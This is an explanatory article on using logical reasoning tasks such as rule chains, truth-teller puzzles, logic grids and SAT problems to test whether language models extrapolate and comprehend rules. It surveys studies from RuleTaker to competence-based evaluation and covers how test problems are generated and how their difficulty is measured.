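# Testing extrapolation and rule comprehension in large models with logical reasoning tasks

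## Rules, proofs and the data a model has seen

A logical reasoning task gives a language model some facts and rules and asks what follows from them. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue a passage. Researchers use these tasks to measure extrapolation and rule comprehension. Extrapolation means that the model correctly answers kinds of problems that were not in its training data, such as problems with longer proofs. Rule comprehension means that its answers change when a rule's meaning changes but not when only the wording does.

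### Facts, rules and queries

A small example has one person in it. Alice is kind and Alice is tall; these are the facts. Three rules (general statements that fix what follows from what) apply to her:

- If kind, then calm.
- If calm and tall, then brave.
- If brave and shy, then loud.

A query is the statement whose truth the problem asks about, for instance "Alice is brave".

Forward chaining settles every such query in a single run. It applies every rule whose conditions all hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until nothing new follows. On the first pass only the first rule applies, and it adds "calm". On the second pass "calm" and "tall" both hold, so the second rule adds "brave". On the third pass the last rule still cannot apply, because it requires Alice to be shy, which no fact states and no rule concludes. Nothing new follows, so the procedure stops. It always stops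 eventually, because the problem contains a finite number of adjectives and every pass but the last adds at least one.

So "brave" is provable and "loud" is not. The depth of a query is the number of successive rule applications needed to reach the answer: 0 for "kind", 1 for "calm", 2 for "brave". When a statement has several proofs, *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses the depth of the shallowest. It also assigns unprovable queries a depth, based on how far back from the query the proof fails. The proof of "loud" fails one rule back, at "shy".

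Whether a statement that can't be proved is false or unknown is a matter of convention. Many tests use the closed-world assumption, which treats such statements as false. This can conflict with common sense. For example, given only the sentence "If my car does not have gas then it is not working", a closed-world reasoner concludes that the car is not working, because it cannot prove that the car has gas.

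Backward chaining instead starts from "loud", looks for a rule that concludes it, finds that the rule needs "brave" and "shy", and fails at "shy". The two procedures always agree on problems like this one, so an observer cannot tell from a list of right answers which procedure produced it.

Deduction applies given rules to reach conclusions that must hold if the premises do, while induction finds the rule behind examples. Someone who reads about many families and works out that a parent's parent is a grandparent is using induction. Some tests that look deductive also require induction. In bAbI, an older set of exercises, the model reads that Mary went to the hallway and must answer where she is. Nobody states the rule that going to a place puts you there, so the model has to learn it from other examples. When researchers train a network on thousands of solved deduction problems, each problem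 is deductive, but the network must learn the general procedure from the examples, and this inductive training is the main reason the scores are hard to interpret.

### How a model learns

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build a model in stages. The model is a neural network, a large set of simple processing units whose connections have adjustable strengths, called weights. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, developers run huge amounts of text through the network. The network predicts each next word or piece of a word, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the piece that actually came next more probable. Fine-tuning continues the training on a narrower set of examples, such as logic questions paired with their answers.

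Reinforcement learning trains a model on answers it produces itself. In the version with automatically checked answers, which *ReSyn* (2026) describes, the model writes several candidate solutions to a question. A checking program gives each solution a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and the training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the rewarded solutions more likely. No human has to write an example solution. Developers use this method heavily for mathematics and programming, and it has helped produce reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace before they answer. A reasoning trace, which many authors call a chain of thought, is the series of intermediate steps leading to the final answer.

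Logic problems suit this kind of training because a program can generate and check as many as needed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, trained models to pick the one statement that follows from a set of facts and rules. The number of training steps T needed to reach 90% accuracy grew with proof depth D as a power law, T ∝ D^γ. With plain if-then rules, the exponent γ was 1.05, so twice the depth took about twice the training. When the rules could also use "and", "not", "or" and "for all", γ was 2.60, so twice the depth took about six times the training. Over the range tested, greater depth required more training but did not prevent the models from learning. A deep problem may therefore be hard for one model and routine for another that was trained on deep problems.

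### Familiar problems and unfamiliar ones

The training distribution is the kinds of problems a model was trained on and how often each kind occurred. Suppose a model was trained on thousands of problems like Alice's, with proofs up to depth 3. A problem about Bob, with other adjectives and a proof of depth 2, has new text but is a familiar kind of problem. A problem with a proof of depth 10 is outside the training distribution. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) divides test problems more finely, using strings of letters. For a model trained on A P P L, a test on A P P L is familiar, one on P A L P puts known letters in a new arrangement, and one on A P P Y contains a letter that was not in the training data.

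A model can score higher on a test simply because the vocabulary of its training data is closer to the test's. In *Benchmarks Are Not That Out of Distribution*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on four collections of text and tested them on ten standard benchmarks. On every benchmark, accuracy was higher when the word frequencies in the training collection were closer to those in the test. Because the collections also differ in quality, they then trained models on parts of individual collections, keeping only the documents whose vocabulary best matched seven chosen tests. In one collection, accuracy on those seven tests rose with each stricter selection, while accuracy on four other tests showed no trend. The models were small and produced no reasoning traces, so the size of the effect may differ in today's large models.

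Developers of commercial models publish little about their training data, so outsiders usually cannot tell which problems are new to a model. Logic puzzles may not be rare in that data. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) describes training on nearly a thousand families of automatically checkable logic tasks. *SAT-RL* (2026) trains on SATBench, a published benchmark of logic puzzles, and uses a different collection to test the model on unfamiliar problems. A benchmark that tests extrapolation when it is published may no longer do so a year later, because newer models may have trained on it.

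### Why use logic

Logic has an advantage over most other subjects here because a computer can work out the right answer, so nobody has to trust a human marker. In *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026) checked their problems with a standard interpreter for Prolog, a programming language built on facts and rules. The interpreter took half a second on the largest problem, which was around 62,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long.

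The problems also need no outside knowledge. In Alice's problem, "kind", "calm" and "brave" are defined only by the rules, so a tester could replace them with invented words without changing any answer. By contrast, a question about which of two people has the better sunscreen tests both reasoning and what the model has read about sunscreen.

For testing extrapolation, the most important advantage of logical reasoning tasks is that the correct procedure stays the same however the problems are sampled. Forward chaining, for example, is correct whether a problem has three rules or three hundred. In many language tasks, the correct procedure changes with the sample. The signs of a positive review differ between films and vacuum cleaners, so a model trained on the first may fail on the second because the task is different. If a model does well on one sample of logic problems and badly on another,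 then, as Zhang and colleagues argue, it was not following the correct procedure on the first sample either. This inference holds only if the second sample does not exceed the model's memory or text limit, since even a person who can add may make a mistake when summing a thousand numbers.

Logical reasoning tasks also make memorization easier to rule out. If each of thirty adjectives can be true or false of Alice, there are more than a billion possible sets of facts about her, even without any rules, and no training set covers them all. A tester can even keep a whole region of possible inputs out of training. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) treat success on such a region as a first sign of extrapolation, because the model has no examples from it to recall.

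### RuleTaker

The idea behind the founding experiment dates to 1959, when John McCarthy proposed the Advice Taker, a program that would accept general knowledge and draw conclusions from it. Later systems of this sort worked, but someone first had to write the knowledge in a formal language, which was laborious. In *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020) tested whether a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, could draw conclusions directly from English sentences. They called their models RuleTakers.

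The researchers needed far more problems than people could write, so they built a generator, a program that produces new problems of a chosen kind and size. It randomly drew up to 16 facts and up to 9 rules, either about people and their attributes or about animals that chase, eat and like one another. A solver, which computes the correct answers by exact search, then derived everything that followed from them and recorded the proofs. If the deepest proof fell short of the target depth, the generator discarded the problem and started over. It took questions from each depth, some from provable statements and some from statements without a proof, and negated enough of them to balance "true" and "false", so random guessing would score 50%. Templates then turned the logic into English. In one problem, Bob is big, big people are rough, and all rough people are green, so "Bob is green" is true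 at depth 2.

The group made five sets of 100,000 examples, with maximum depths of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5, where depth 0 means looking up a stated fact. They fine-tuned a separate copy of RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, on each set. The input was the facts, the rules and the query, and the output was true or false, with no reasoning trace. No combination of facts and rules appeared in both training and test. Every model scored at least 99% on new problems from its own set. The table shows each model's percentage accuracy on the deepest set, by question depth.

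| Depth of question | Trained to depth 0 | Trained to depth 1 | Trained to depth 2 | Trained to depth 3 | Trained to depth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 57.9 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.5 | 98.4 |
| 2 | 34.3 | 36.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 |
| 3 | 20.4 | 23.1 | 71.1 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| 4 | 10.2 | 11.4 | 43.4 | 98.8 | 99.2 |
| 5 | 11.2 | 12.3 | 37.2 | 97.6 | 99.8 |

The paper's best-known result is for the model trained to depth 3. It had never seen a proof of four or five steps, but it answered 98.8% and 97.6% of those questions correctly. The abstract gives the accuracy on deeper chains as 95% or more. The result for training to depth 2 deserves as much attention. That model's accuracy fell to 71.1% at depth 3 and 37.2% at depth 5, below the 50% expected from guessing. Scores that low come from a systematic error. The model trained only on lookups, for example,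 had learned to label every statement false unless it appeared in the text, and most of the deep questions were true. The successful model was tested only two steps past its training depth, which tells us little about how it would do ten steps past it.

Clark and colleagues also tested how deleting sentences affected the answers. When they deleted a sentence that a proof needed, the model correctly changed its answer from true to false 81% of the time. When they deleted an irrelevant sentence, it kept its answer over 99% of the time. A formal theorem prover would score 100% on both tests. On a classic puzzle about which birds can fly, whose wording was new to the models, those with any training beyond lookups answered nearly every question correctly. Results were weaker on problems about electrical circuits. On the largest version, the model with the deepest training scored 76.7%, against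 97.5% for the one trained to depth 1, and almost all the failures at greater training depths involved a type of question that the generator had seldom produced. On problems paraphrased by people, the best model trained without paraphrases scored 66.6%, while a model also trained on paraphrases scored 98.8%. The content of the training data helps explain both weak results.

"Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language" concludes that transformers can serve as limited "soft theorem provers" over rules in plain English. It claims only that the models reproduce the inputs and outputs of a formal reasoner, and leaves open whether their internal processes count as reasoning.

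Later work supports that caution. Richardson and Sabharwal (2022) found in *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability* that RuleTaker's random sampling had yielded only the easiest sort of deductive problem. Greater depth also remains difficult, even though forward chaining is the same procedure at depth 20 as at depth 2. Al-Negheimish and colleagues gave eight reasoning models Prolog problems of depth up to 22. All did very well on shallow problems, but most were near chance beyond depth 10, and the best, GPT-5.5, scored 67% at depth 20. Unlike RuleTaker, these models had no special training on the task, and some of their errors may come from a limit on output length.

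A network could get 99% on RuleTaker's questions by learning to chain rules, or by learning something else that gives the same answers on problems of that kind. RuleTaker did not establish which of these its network had learned. Zhang and colleagues later showed that near-perfect scores can come from shortcuts, which are features, such as the number of rules, that predict the answer without any reasoning.

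## Stating what a score is meant to show

RuleTaker's 99% score fits several accounts of what the network learned, so a tester should write down which claim a score is meant to support before generating any problems. Many benchmark designers skip this step. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, more than half of which had a contested definition of what they measured or none. A test's label can therefore mislead. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found cases where tests with a similar format correlated more strongly with each other than with tests of the same concept.

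A logic test can support three claims. The narrowest is that the model solves problems drawn the same way as those in the test, as RuleTaker's models clearly did.

A wider claim is that the model extrapolates to a specific set of problems outside its training distribution. The set has to be specified because "harder problems" is too vague. For RuleTaker's depth-3 model, this set would be problems of depth 4 and 5 with the same vocabulary and sentence templates as the training problems.

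The remaining claim is that the model comprehends the rule. Take the rule "If calm and tall, then brave" from Alice's problem. If a tester changes "tall" to "short", Alice is no longer provably brave, and the model's answer should change. If the tester writes "Anyone who is both calm and tall is brave" instead, the answer should stay the same.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that authors also state how they administered the test and what decision the score should inform. For logic problems, the test conditions include the prompt, the output length limit and whether the model may reason before it answers.

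### Extrapolation and comprehension can come apart

A model can keep succeeding on longer and longer problems without using the rule, as Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025) show in *SSA*. They trained small transformers to judge whether every number in a sequence is positive. The training sequences had up to 40 numbers, drawn from a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1, so large numbers almost never occurred. The models judged much longer sequences correctly. But when a sequence contained one large number, such as 70, they based the answer almost entirely on that number and called the sequence all positive, even if it contained negatives. A network tested on single numbers got every sign right, however large the number, so failure to recognize signs doesn't explain the error. The models had learned a procedure that gives the same answers as the "every" rule as long as no number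 is much larger than the others.

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe a similar case caused by a flaw in their own problem generator. Each problem describes a line of people, with one sentence for each neighbouring pair ("Amy is in front of Bob"), and asks whether one person is in front of another. An early version of the generator also listed everyone's names in the order of the line. Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned on these problems, scored at least 99% at every size up to 2,048 people. With the names shuffled, it scored 62% on the original wording and 66% on an equivalent one, only a few points better than before fine-tuning.

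Even the corrected problems can be solved with a shortcut. Every question is about the two people at the ends of the line, and the person at the front is never behind anyone. A single sentence mentioning that person therefore settles the answer, whether the line has four people or a thousand. The shortcut is logically sound but doesn't require chaining statements together, so Jiang and Zhai treat the length of the line as a measure of input size, not of reasoning steps.

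A model can also use the right rule and still fail on long problems. Jiang and Zhai let Qwen3.5-27B reason for up to 24,000 tokens. Of the problems it finished, it got 100% right in the original wording and 99.6% in the equivalent wording. Of all problems, it got only 87% and 79% right, because many attempts ran out of tokens. Small errors can also accumulate over many steps, which may explain the steady decay in accuracy that *seqBench* (2025) found in every model it tested.

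### Plus and quus

More right answers can't fully settle whether a model has the rule. The reason comes from an argument that the philosopher Saul Kripke published in 1982, based on Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks about following rules. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies this argument to language models.

Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 plus 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic replies that the word "plus", as you have used it so far, might have meant a different function, "quus":

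- x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
- x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have done fits quus as well as it fits plus, but quus gives 5 for 68 + 57. The sceptic accepts that 68 + 57 is 125 and asks what in your past use made "plus" refer to addition. Checking the answer to 68 + 57 would rule out this version of quus, but a version that differs from addition only for numbers larger than any tested would still fit. However many sums you check, infinitely many such functions will fit them all.

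One reply is that you were always disposed to answer 125. Barman and colleagues object that the sceptic can still ask what makes this a disposition to add and not to "quadd". A language model's closest equivalent to a disposition is the set of probabilities it gives to possible next words, and training fits those to finite data too. Another reply appeals to learning in the limit, where a learner keeps a hypothesis until a counterexample turns up. That assumes the words keep the same meaning as the examples accumulate, which the sceptic disputes.

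Kripke's answer was that a community's practice of correcting its members determines which continuation is right. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) infers that a machine can match the patterns of arithmetic without following the rule of addition, because following a rule requires taking part in such a practice. If that is right, no test of outputs alone could show that a machine follows a rule in this sense. The definition of rule comprehension used here is more modest and concerns only how answers respond to changes in the rule and its wording.

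Barman and colleagues compare a model's training data to the sums you have already done. A benchmark of unfamiliar problems only adds a finite number of cases, so they conclude that a good score does not by itself show that the model has acquired the rule. They say evaluators should also test whether a model can form the general rule and whether it can apply that rule reliably as problems become less familiar, and should score the two abilities separately.

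For neural networks, a function like quus is a practical possibility. Barman and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, on sums of numbers with up to 20 digits. It got 76% of new sums in that range right, but none with 21 or 22 digits. When they added position markers that help the model line up the digit columns, it scored 73% at 21 and 22 digits and 34% at 23 and 24. The examples alone had left open how to extend them to longer numbers, and the markers changed how the model did this without giving it any instructions for adding or carrying.

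### Giving the model the rule

A model might fail on long inputs because it never learned the procedure, so Barman and colleagues tried stating it in the prompt. They asked Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct whether all the numbers in a sequence were positive. One prompt contained only the task, while the other added a procedure: assume the statement is true, read from left to right, and switch to false at the first counterexample. The procedure improved accuracy on short and medium-length sequences, but accuracy still collapsed as the sequences got longer.

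Their experiment on addition shows how large such a collapse can be. The prompt gave a recursive rule that adds the last digits of two numbers plus any carry, writes down one digit of the result, and repeats on the remaining digits. The model had to record its position after every step and then give the sum. With 100 problems at each length, Llama-3.1-70B fell from 82% correct at 5 digits to 0% at 35. Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, fell from 90% to 39%.

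We can learn more from the recorded steps than from the sums. With 5-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B got 90 sums right but recorded the steps correctly for only 24 of them. Across all lengths, it removed the last digits correctly in more than 99.9% of steps but got the carry right in only 49.4%, about as often as if it had always guessed the same value. For 55,900 + 40,560, its written steps lead to 100,000, but it gave the correct final answer, 96,460.

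Qwen3-32B evidently had another way to add five-digit numbers, so its correct sums are poor evidence that it followed the rule in the prompt. A claim about comprehension therefore has to name the rule, because "the model understands addition" and "the model can carry out this addition procedure" need different evidence.

### Ruling out other explanations

The sceptic's argument applies to every finite test, including tests of people, so it can't be used to tell good tests from bad ones. A tester can still list other explanations for a model's success and find problems where each would lead to a different answer than the rule. A sum with a number above 57 distinguishes plus from the original quus. A large positive number among negatives distinguishes "every number is positive" from "the largest number is positive". Each problem rules out some explanations and leaves others, and the tester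 has to judge which of those are plausible enough to test.

This method can also produce evidence in a model's favour. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) tests the idea that language models only reproduce superficial word patterns. The researchers described fictional languages with unusual rules and asked models to use them without example outputs. Familiar word patterns often pointed towards the wrong output. The researchers collected 50 outputs per rule from each of five model configurations. For every rule they analysed, at least one configuration clearly followed it, and for most rules, most configurations did. Some translations matched the answer key exactly. Superficial patterns alone explain these results poorly, although the experiment does not identify what the models represented internally.

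### Competence-based evaluation

Jiang and Zhai's competence-based evaluation tests one rule across many sizes and wordings. They take the term "competence" from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguished a speaker's knowledge of a language (competence) from the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion (performance).

The tester chooses a rule and builds a generator that can change the size of a problem without changing the rule. The generator draws a problem z, and a solver computes its correct answer. The tester then writes z in several presentations, numbered 0 to K, which differ in wording or sentence order but have the same answer. Let C_k be 1 if the model answers presentation k correctly and 0 if it does not. The competence condition is

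C_0 = C_1 = … = C_K = 1

for every problem in the chosen family, at every size. A single wrong answer violates the condition. Since no finite test covers the whole family, passing one only supports the claim for the sizes and presentations tested.

When each problem has two presentations, R is the share of problems where both answers are right, D the share where both are wrong, and U the share where exactly one is right. The three add up to 1. Average accuracy is R + U/2, and invariance, the share of problems where the model gives the same answer twice, is R + D. The competence profile is the set of R, D and U values at each problem size.

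A model can have similar accuracy on two wordings of the same problems and still answer many of them inconsistently. GPT-5-mini scored 70% on the original problems and 72% on the equivalent ones. Given those scores, R, the share of problems answered correctly in both wordings, could have been anywhere from 42%, if the errors overlapped as little as possible, to 70%, if they overlapped as much as possible. It was 54.6%. The model was right in one wording and wrong in the other on 32.9% of the problems, but the changes in each direction were nearly equal, so its accuracy barely differed.

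Invariance can mislead too, because a model that always answers "yes" is perfectly consistent. Jiang and Zhai correct for this with

κ = (ι − e) / (1 − e), where e = q² + (1 − q)²

Here ι is the invariance, q is the share of "yes" answers, and e is the agreement expected if the model answered "yes" to each wording independently at rate q. If a model answers "yes" 90% of the time, e is 82%. Qwen3.5-9B gave matching answers on 75% of pairs with eight people in the line, but its κ averaged 0.00 over all sizes.

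In the main experiment, the equivalent version reversed some sentences ("Bob is behind Amy") and reshuffled their order. The researchers tested six models, with reasoning off or set to the minimum, on lines of 4 to 1,024 people, using 200 pairs at each size. None met the competence condition over the whole range. GPT-4.1 answered both versions correctly on 97.0% of the shortest problems and 56.8% of the longest. Its accuracy on the original wording of the longest problems was 77.5%, which considerably overstates its reliability.

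Vocabulary also affected accuracy. Replacing "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right" lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original presentation from 93.1% to 70.9%, although the underlying orders were identical. With the new wording, GPT-4.1 answered "yes" to 78% of the questions, but "no" was correct for half of them. The same replacement raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy from 81.4% to 86.2%.

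Jiang and Zhai also tested if-then rules like those in Alice's problem, with invented words and two ways of phrasing each rule. Qwen3.5-27B answered both versions correctly 95.5% of the time with 4 rules and 42.5% of the time with 32. With 32 rules, all eight models in this experiment were within four percentage points of chance on the original wording. Proof depth and the amount of irrelevant material changed along with the number of rules, so the experiment does not show which of them caused the decline.

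On lines of up to 1,024 people, GPT-5.4 scored 77.1% on the original wording when it answered without reasoning. At high reasoning effort, it scored 99.9% on that wording and 99.4% on the equivalent one. Much of the weakness in the main experiment may therefore come from making models answer immediately. With 2,048 people, GPT-5.4 at high effort scored 94% on the original wording but only 65% on the equivalent one, even though no answer hit the output limit. The generator used a different method to choose which sentences to reverse at that size, so length may not be the only cause of the lower scores.

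### People make mistakes too

No person would meet the competence condition either. An accountant who gets a 35-digit sum wrong still understands addition, and it seems unfair to demand more of a model. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses this double standard, in which people expect near-perfect accuracy from neural networks but ignore human slips.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as the capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions. A competent model can still fail because the test also requires an unrelated skill, the model is allowed too little computation, or another process inside the network interferes. They describe a study in which people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and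 feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

One failure on a long problem does not show that a model lacks the rule, but some patterns of error are hard to explain as slips. A person who gets each column of a sum right 99% of the time, with independent errors, will get about 70% of 35-digit sums completely right (0.99³⁵ ≈ 0.70), and almost every step will still be correct. Qwen3-32B's carries, by contrast, were no better than guesses. GPT-4.1 lost 22 points after a change of vocabulary, and length does not explain the loss because the lines were just as long as before. Qwen3.5-27B's unfinished answers are weaker evidence that it lacks the rule, because its finished answers were almost all correct.

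It is reasonable to allow occasional errors and examine what they depend on. Errors that disappear when the model has more room for intermediate steps suggest a limit on performance. Errors that depend on wording, the order of names or the size of one number suggest that the model is using something other than the rule. The model's method does not have to resemble a person's. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a network with its own general algorithm for addition would be competent, but one that had memorized a huge table of sums would not.

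The table lists the evidence each claim requires and the results that would count against it.

| Claim | Evidence required | Results that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model solves this sample | Accuracy on new problems from the same generator, with enough problems for a useful margin of error (about 7 percentage points either way for 200 problems and a score near 50%) | Low accuracy on new problems of the same kind |
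| The model extrapolates to a named wider set | A range stated in advance and known to lie outside the training distribution; high accuracy throughout it, including the far end; enough output room to finish | A sharp fall in accuracy just past the training range, or success only at its near edge |
| The model comprehends a named rule | Answers that change correctly when the rule changes and stay correct when only the wording does, at several sizes; problems chosen to separate the rule from plausible shortcuts; correct intermediate steps, if the claim is about a particular procedure | Errors that depend on wording, name order or other features irrelevant to the rule; right answers that contradict the model's own recorded steps |

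## Generating problems and computing the right answers

Testing one rule at many sizes and in many wordings requires thousands of problems with reliable answers, so testers use a program to generate them. The program's author first chooses a logic, which determines what the problems can express. The program then samples a structure in that logic, computes the answer with a solver, checks that the answer is unique, turns the structure into sentences, and records the problem's difficulty. Published benchmarks contain mistakes from several of these steps.

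### One puzzle from start to finish

Puzzles about knights and knaves make a good example because they are small and need only "true" and "false". Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and everyone is one or the other. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, built a generator for them. The tester sets the number of people and how complicated their statements can be, and the program gives each person a random statement built with "and", "or", "not", "if" and "if and only if". Suppose it produces these three:

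- A says "B is a knave".
- B says "A and C are the same type".
- C says "A is a knight".

Let the letter A also stand for the claim that A is a knight, and likewise for B and C. Each person is a knight if and only if that person's statement is true. With ⇔ for "if and only if" and ¬ for "not", the puzzle becomes three conditions that must all hold:

- A ⇔ ¬B
- B ⇔ (A ⇔ C)
- C ⇔ A

Three people of two possible types give 2³ = 8 assignments, few enough to list.

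| A | B | C | A ⇔ ¬B | B ⇔ (A ⇔ C) | C ⇔ A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| knight | knight | knight | fails | holds | holds |
| knight | knight | knave | fails | fails | fails |
| knight | knave | knight | holds | fails | holds |
| knight | knave | knave | holds | holds | fails |
| knave | knight | knight | holds | fails | fails |
| **knave** | **knight** | **knave** | **holds** | **holds** | **holds** |
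| knave | knave | knight | fails | holds | fails |
| knave | knave | knave | fails | fails | holds |

The only solution is that A is a knave, B is a knight and C is a knave. A person can find it faster by starting with C, whose condition makes A and C the same type. B's statement is therefore true, so B is a knight. A called B a knave, which is false, so A and C are both knaves.

The table also shows that the puzzle needs all three statements. If the generator dropped C's statement, the fourth row would become a second solution, and the answer key would wrongly mark it incorrect. Other sets of statements have no solution. If A said "I am a knave", the condition would be A ⇔ ¬A, which is never true. Xie and colleagues estimated from 100,000 random eight-person puzzles that only about 30% have exactly one solution, so a generator that doesn't check for a unique solution would produce mostly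 defective puzzles.

For larger puzzles, a solver can check whether a solution is unique without listing every assignment. It finds one solution, adds a condition that forbids it, and searches again. If the second search finds nothing, the solution is unique.

Templates and random names then turn the formulas into English. The number of possible puzzles depends heavily on how many people are in each one. Under the settings that Xie and colleagues used, there are about 10²⁴ different eight-person puzzles, but so few two-person puzzles that they trained on only 200 of them, compared with 1,000 for each larger size.

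### Families of problems

*SAT-RL* mentions Enigmata, a collection of 36 puzzle families. Families differ mainly in what the tester can control and how the generator ensures the answer is correct.

Rule chains like those in RuleTaker let the tester control depth, the number of rules and the amount of irrelevant material. With simple if-then rules such as Alice's, forward chaining always ends with the same set of conclusions, so every query has exactly one answer once the tester decides whether "unprovable" means false or unknown.

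Logic grids describe a row of houses and ask who lives in each one, what they drink, and so on. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) generates each puzzle from its solution. The program fills in a random grid, so a solution exists, and lists every clue that is true of it. It then deletes clues one at a time, keeping each deletion only if a solver confirms that the original grid is still the only solution. It is more likely to try deleting direct clues, such as "The tea drinker lives in House 3", because they would make the puzzle too easy.

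A satisfiability problem, or SAT problem, lists conditions and asks whether any assignment of true and false meets them all. The conditions are usually clauses, which join variables or their negations with "or". Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SATBench*, turned such formulas into 2,100 short stories. One of their examples, about three musicians, comes down to four conditions:

- Carol performs in rock.
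- Bob does not perform in jazz, or Alice does.
- Alice does not perform in jazz.
- Carol does not perform in rock, or Bob performs in jazz.

Carol performs in rock, so the last condition requires Bob to perform in jazz. But the second condition rules this out because Alice does not perform in jazz, so the problem has no solution.

In SATBench, a program samples a formula and a SAT solver determines whether it has a solution. GPT-4o then invents a background story, gives each variable a meaning in it, and translates the clauses into conditions. A puzzle is kept only if it passes two automatic checks. In the first, GPT-4o compares the conditions with the original clauses to find missing or extra ones. In the second, a language model translates the conditions back into a formula, and a solver checks that this formula and the original are either both solvable or both unsolvable.

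The researchers inspected 100 examples and found that all the background stories and variable meanings were sound, but only 97% of the clause translations were correct. One clause meant that if Dr. Brown is assigned project 0, Dr. Brown is also assigned project 1, but the story had "If Dr. Brown is not assigned project 0" instead. The solver check can miss this kind of error because one wrong clause may not change the puzzle's answer.

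In a hidden-rule task, a model sees some example inputs and outputs and must work out the rule and apply it to a new input. In *A2RBench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the rule as a Python function f, and a program runs f to produce the outputs, so the examples always agree with the rule. One rule rearranges a list, turning A B C D E into A D B E C. The language model must also write a function g that undoes the rule, and the program checks that g(f(x)) = x for each input.

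That check catches many bugs, but it also excludes rules that lose information. Sorting a list, for instance, can't be undone, because many lists have the same sorted version. Ma and colleagues prove that passing the check guarantees a unique solution, but this holds only once the rule is known. In their own example, [1, 2] becomes [2, 4] and [3, 4] becomes [6, 8]. The rule could be "double each number" or "double the first number, then add 2 to get the second". Both rules turn [5, 6] into [10, 12], but the first turns [5, 9] into [10, 18] and the second turns it into [10, 12]. This is a small version of the plus and quus problem, and Ma and colleagues respond by treating the simplest rule that fits as the correct one.

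| Family | What the tester sets | How the generator gets the answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule chains | Depth, number of rules, irrelevant material | Forward chaining | Simple for an algorithm at any length |
| Truth-teller puzzles | Number of people, complexity of statements | A solver tests the equivalences | Most random puzzles have no solution or several |
| Logic grids | Houses, attributes, types of clue | The generator starts from the solution and removes clues | A model can assume that a solution exists |
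| Satisfiability problems | Variables and clauses | A SAT solver decides the formula | Guessing scores 50% on a yes-or-no question |
| Hidden-rule tasks | The rule, the examples and the new input | The generator runs the rule as code | Several rules may fit the examples |

### Why satisfiability is hard, and when it isn't

Trying every assignment works for three people, but n variables have 2ⁿ assignments. SATBench's puzzles average 35.8 variables, and 36 variables give about 69 billion assignments. Practical solvers avoid most of this work by giving one variable a value, following the consequences, and backing up when they reach a contradiction. On the worst formulas, though, their running time can still grow exponentially with the number of variables.

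Satisfiability is NP-complete. This means a proposed solution is quick to check, and a fast method for all satisfiability problems would give a fast method for every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Logic grids of unlimited size are also NP-complete.

These statements are about the worst case, and a random sample may contain few bad cases or none. Richardson and Sabharwal point out that unit propagation can settle RuleTaker's chains. It fills in each value that a rule forces, then the values those force in turn, and never has to guess. Its running time grows in proportion to the length of the problem.

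Random 3-SAT, where every clause has three parts, shows how much the sampling matters. A clause fails only if all three parts are false, so it rules out one eighth of the assignments. A random formula with n variables and m clauses therefore has, on average,

2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ

solutions. With 10 variables and 10 clauses, that is about 269 of the 1,024 assignments, and almost any search soon finds one. With 100 clauses the average is about 0.002, and contradictions appear quickly. With 43 clauses it is about 3, and a solver may have to look through much of the space before it finds a solution or can rule one out.

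*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hardest random formulas have about 4.27 clauses per variable. At that ratio, a large formula is about as likely to have a solution as not, and solver times peak. A tester who ignores the ratio can produce thousands of long but easy problems. Richardson and Sabharwal's generator keeps the ratio within a chosen range, so it can concentrate on hard problems.

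The same region was hard for language models. Hazra and colleagues turned formulas with up to 10 variables into puzzles about ordering food for a group, and asked models for a menu that satisfied everyone. Most of the 2025 models they tested dropped to about 10% accuracy in the hard region and did much better on either side of it. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, was the exception and did better in the hard region than the others did in the easy ones. A computer can check all 1,024 assignments of 10 variables almost instantly, so the difficulty did not come from the size of the puzzles.

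### Measuring difficulty

Depth measures the number of steps in a proof but not how hard each step is to find. A five-step proof is easy if only one rule applies at each step, and much harder if twenty rules apply and most don't help reach the conclusion. "Depth" also has other meanings in this field. In Xie and colleagues' generator, it is how deeply the "and"s and "or"s are nested inside one person's statement.

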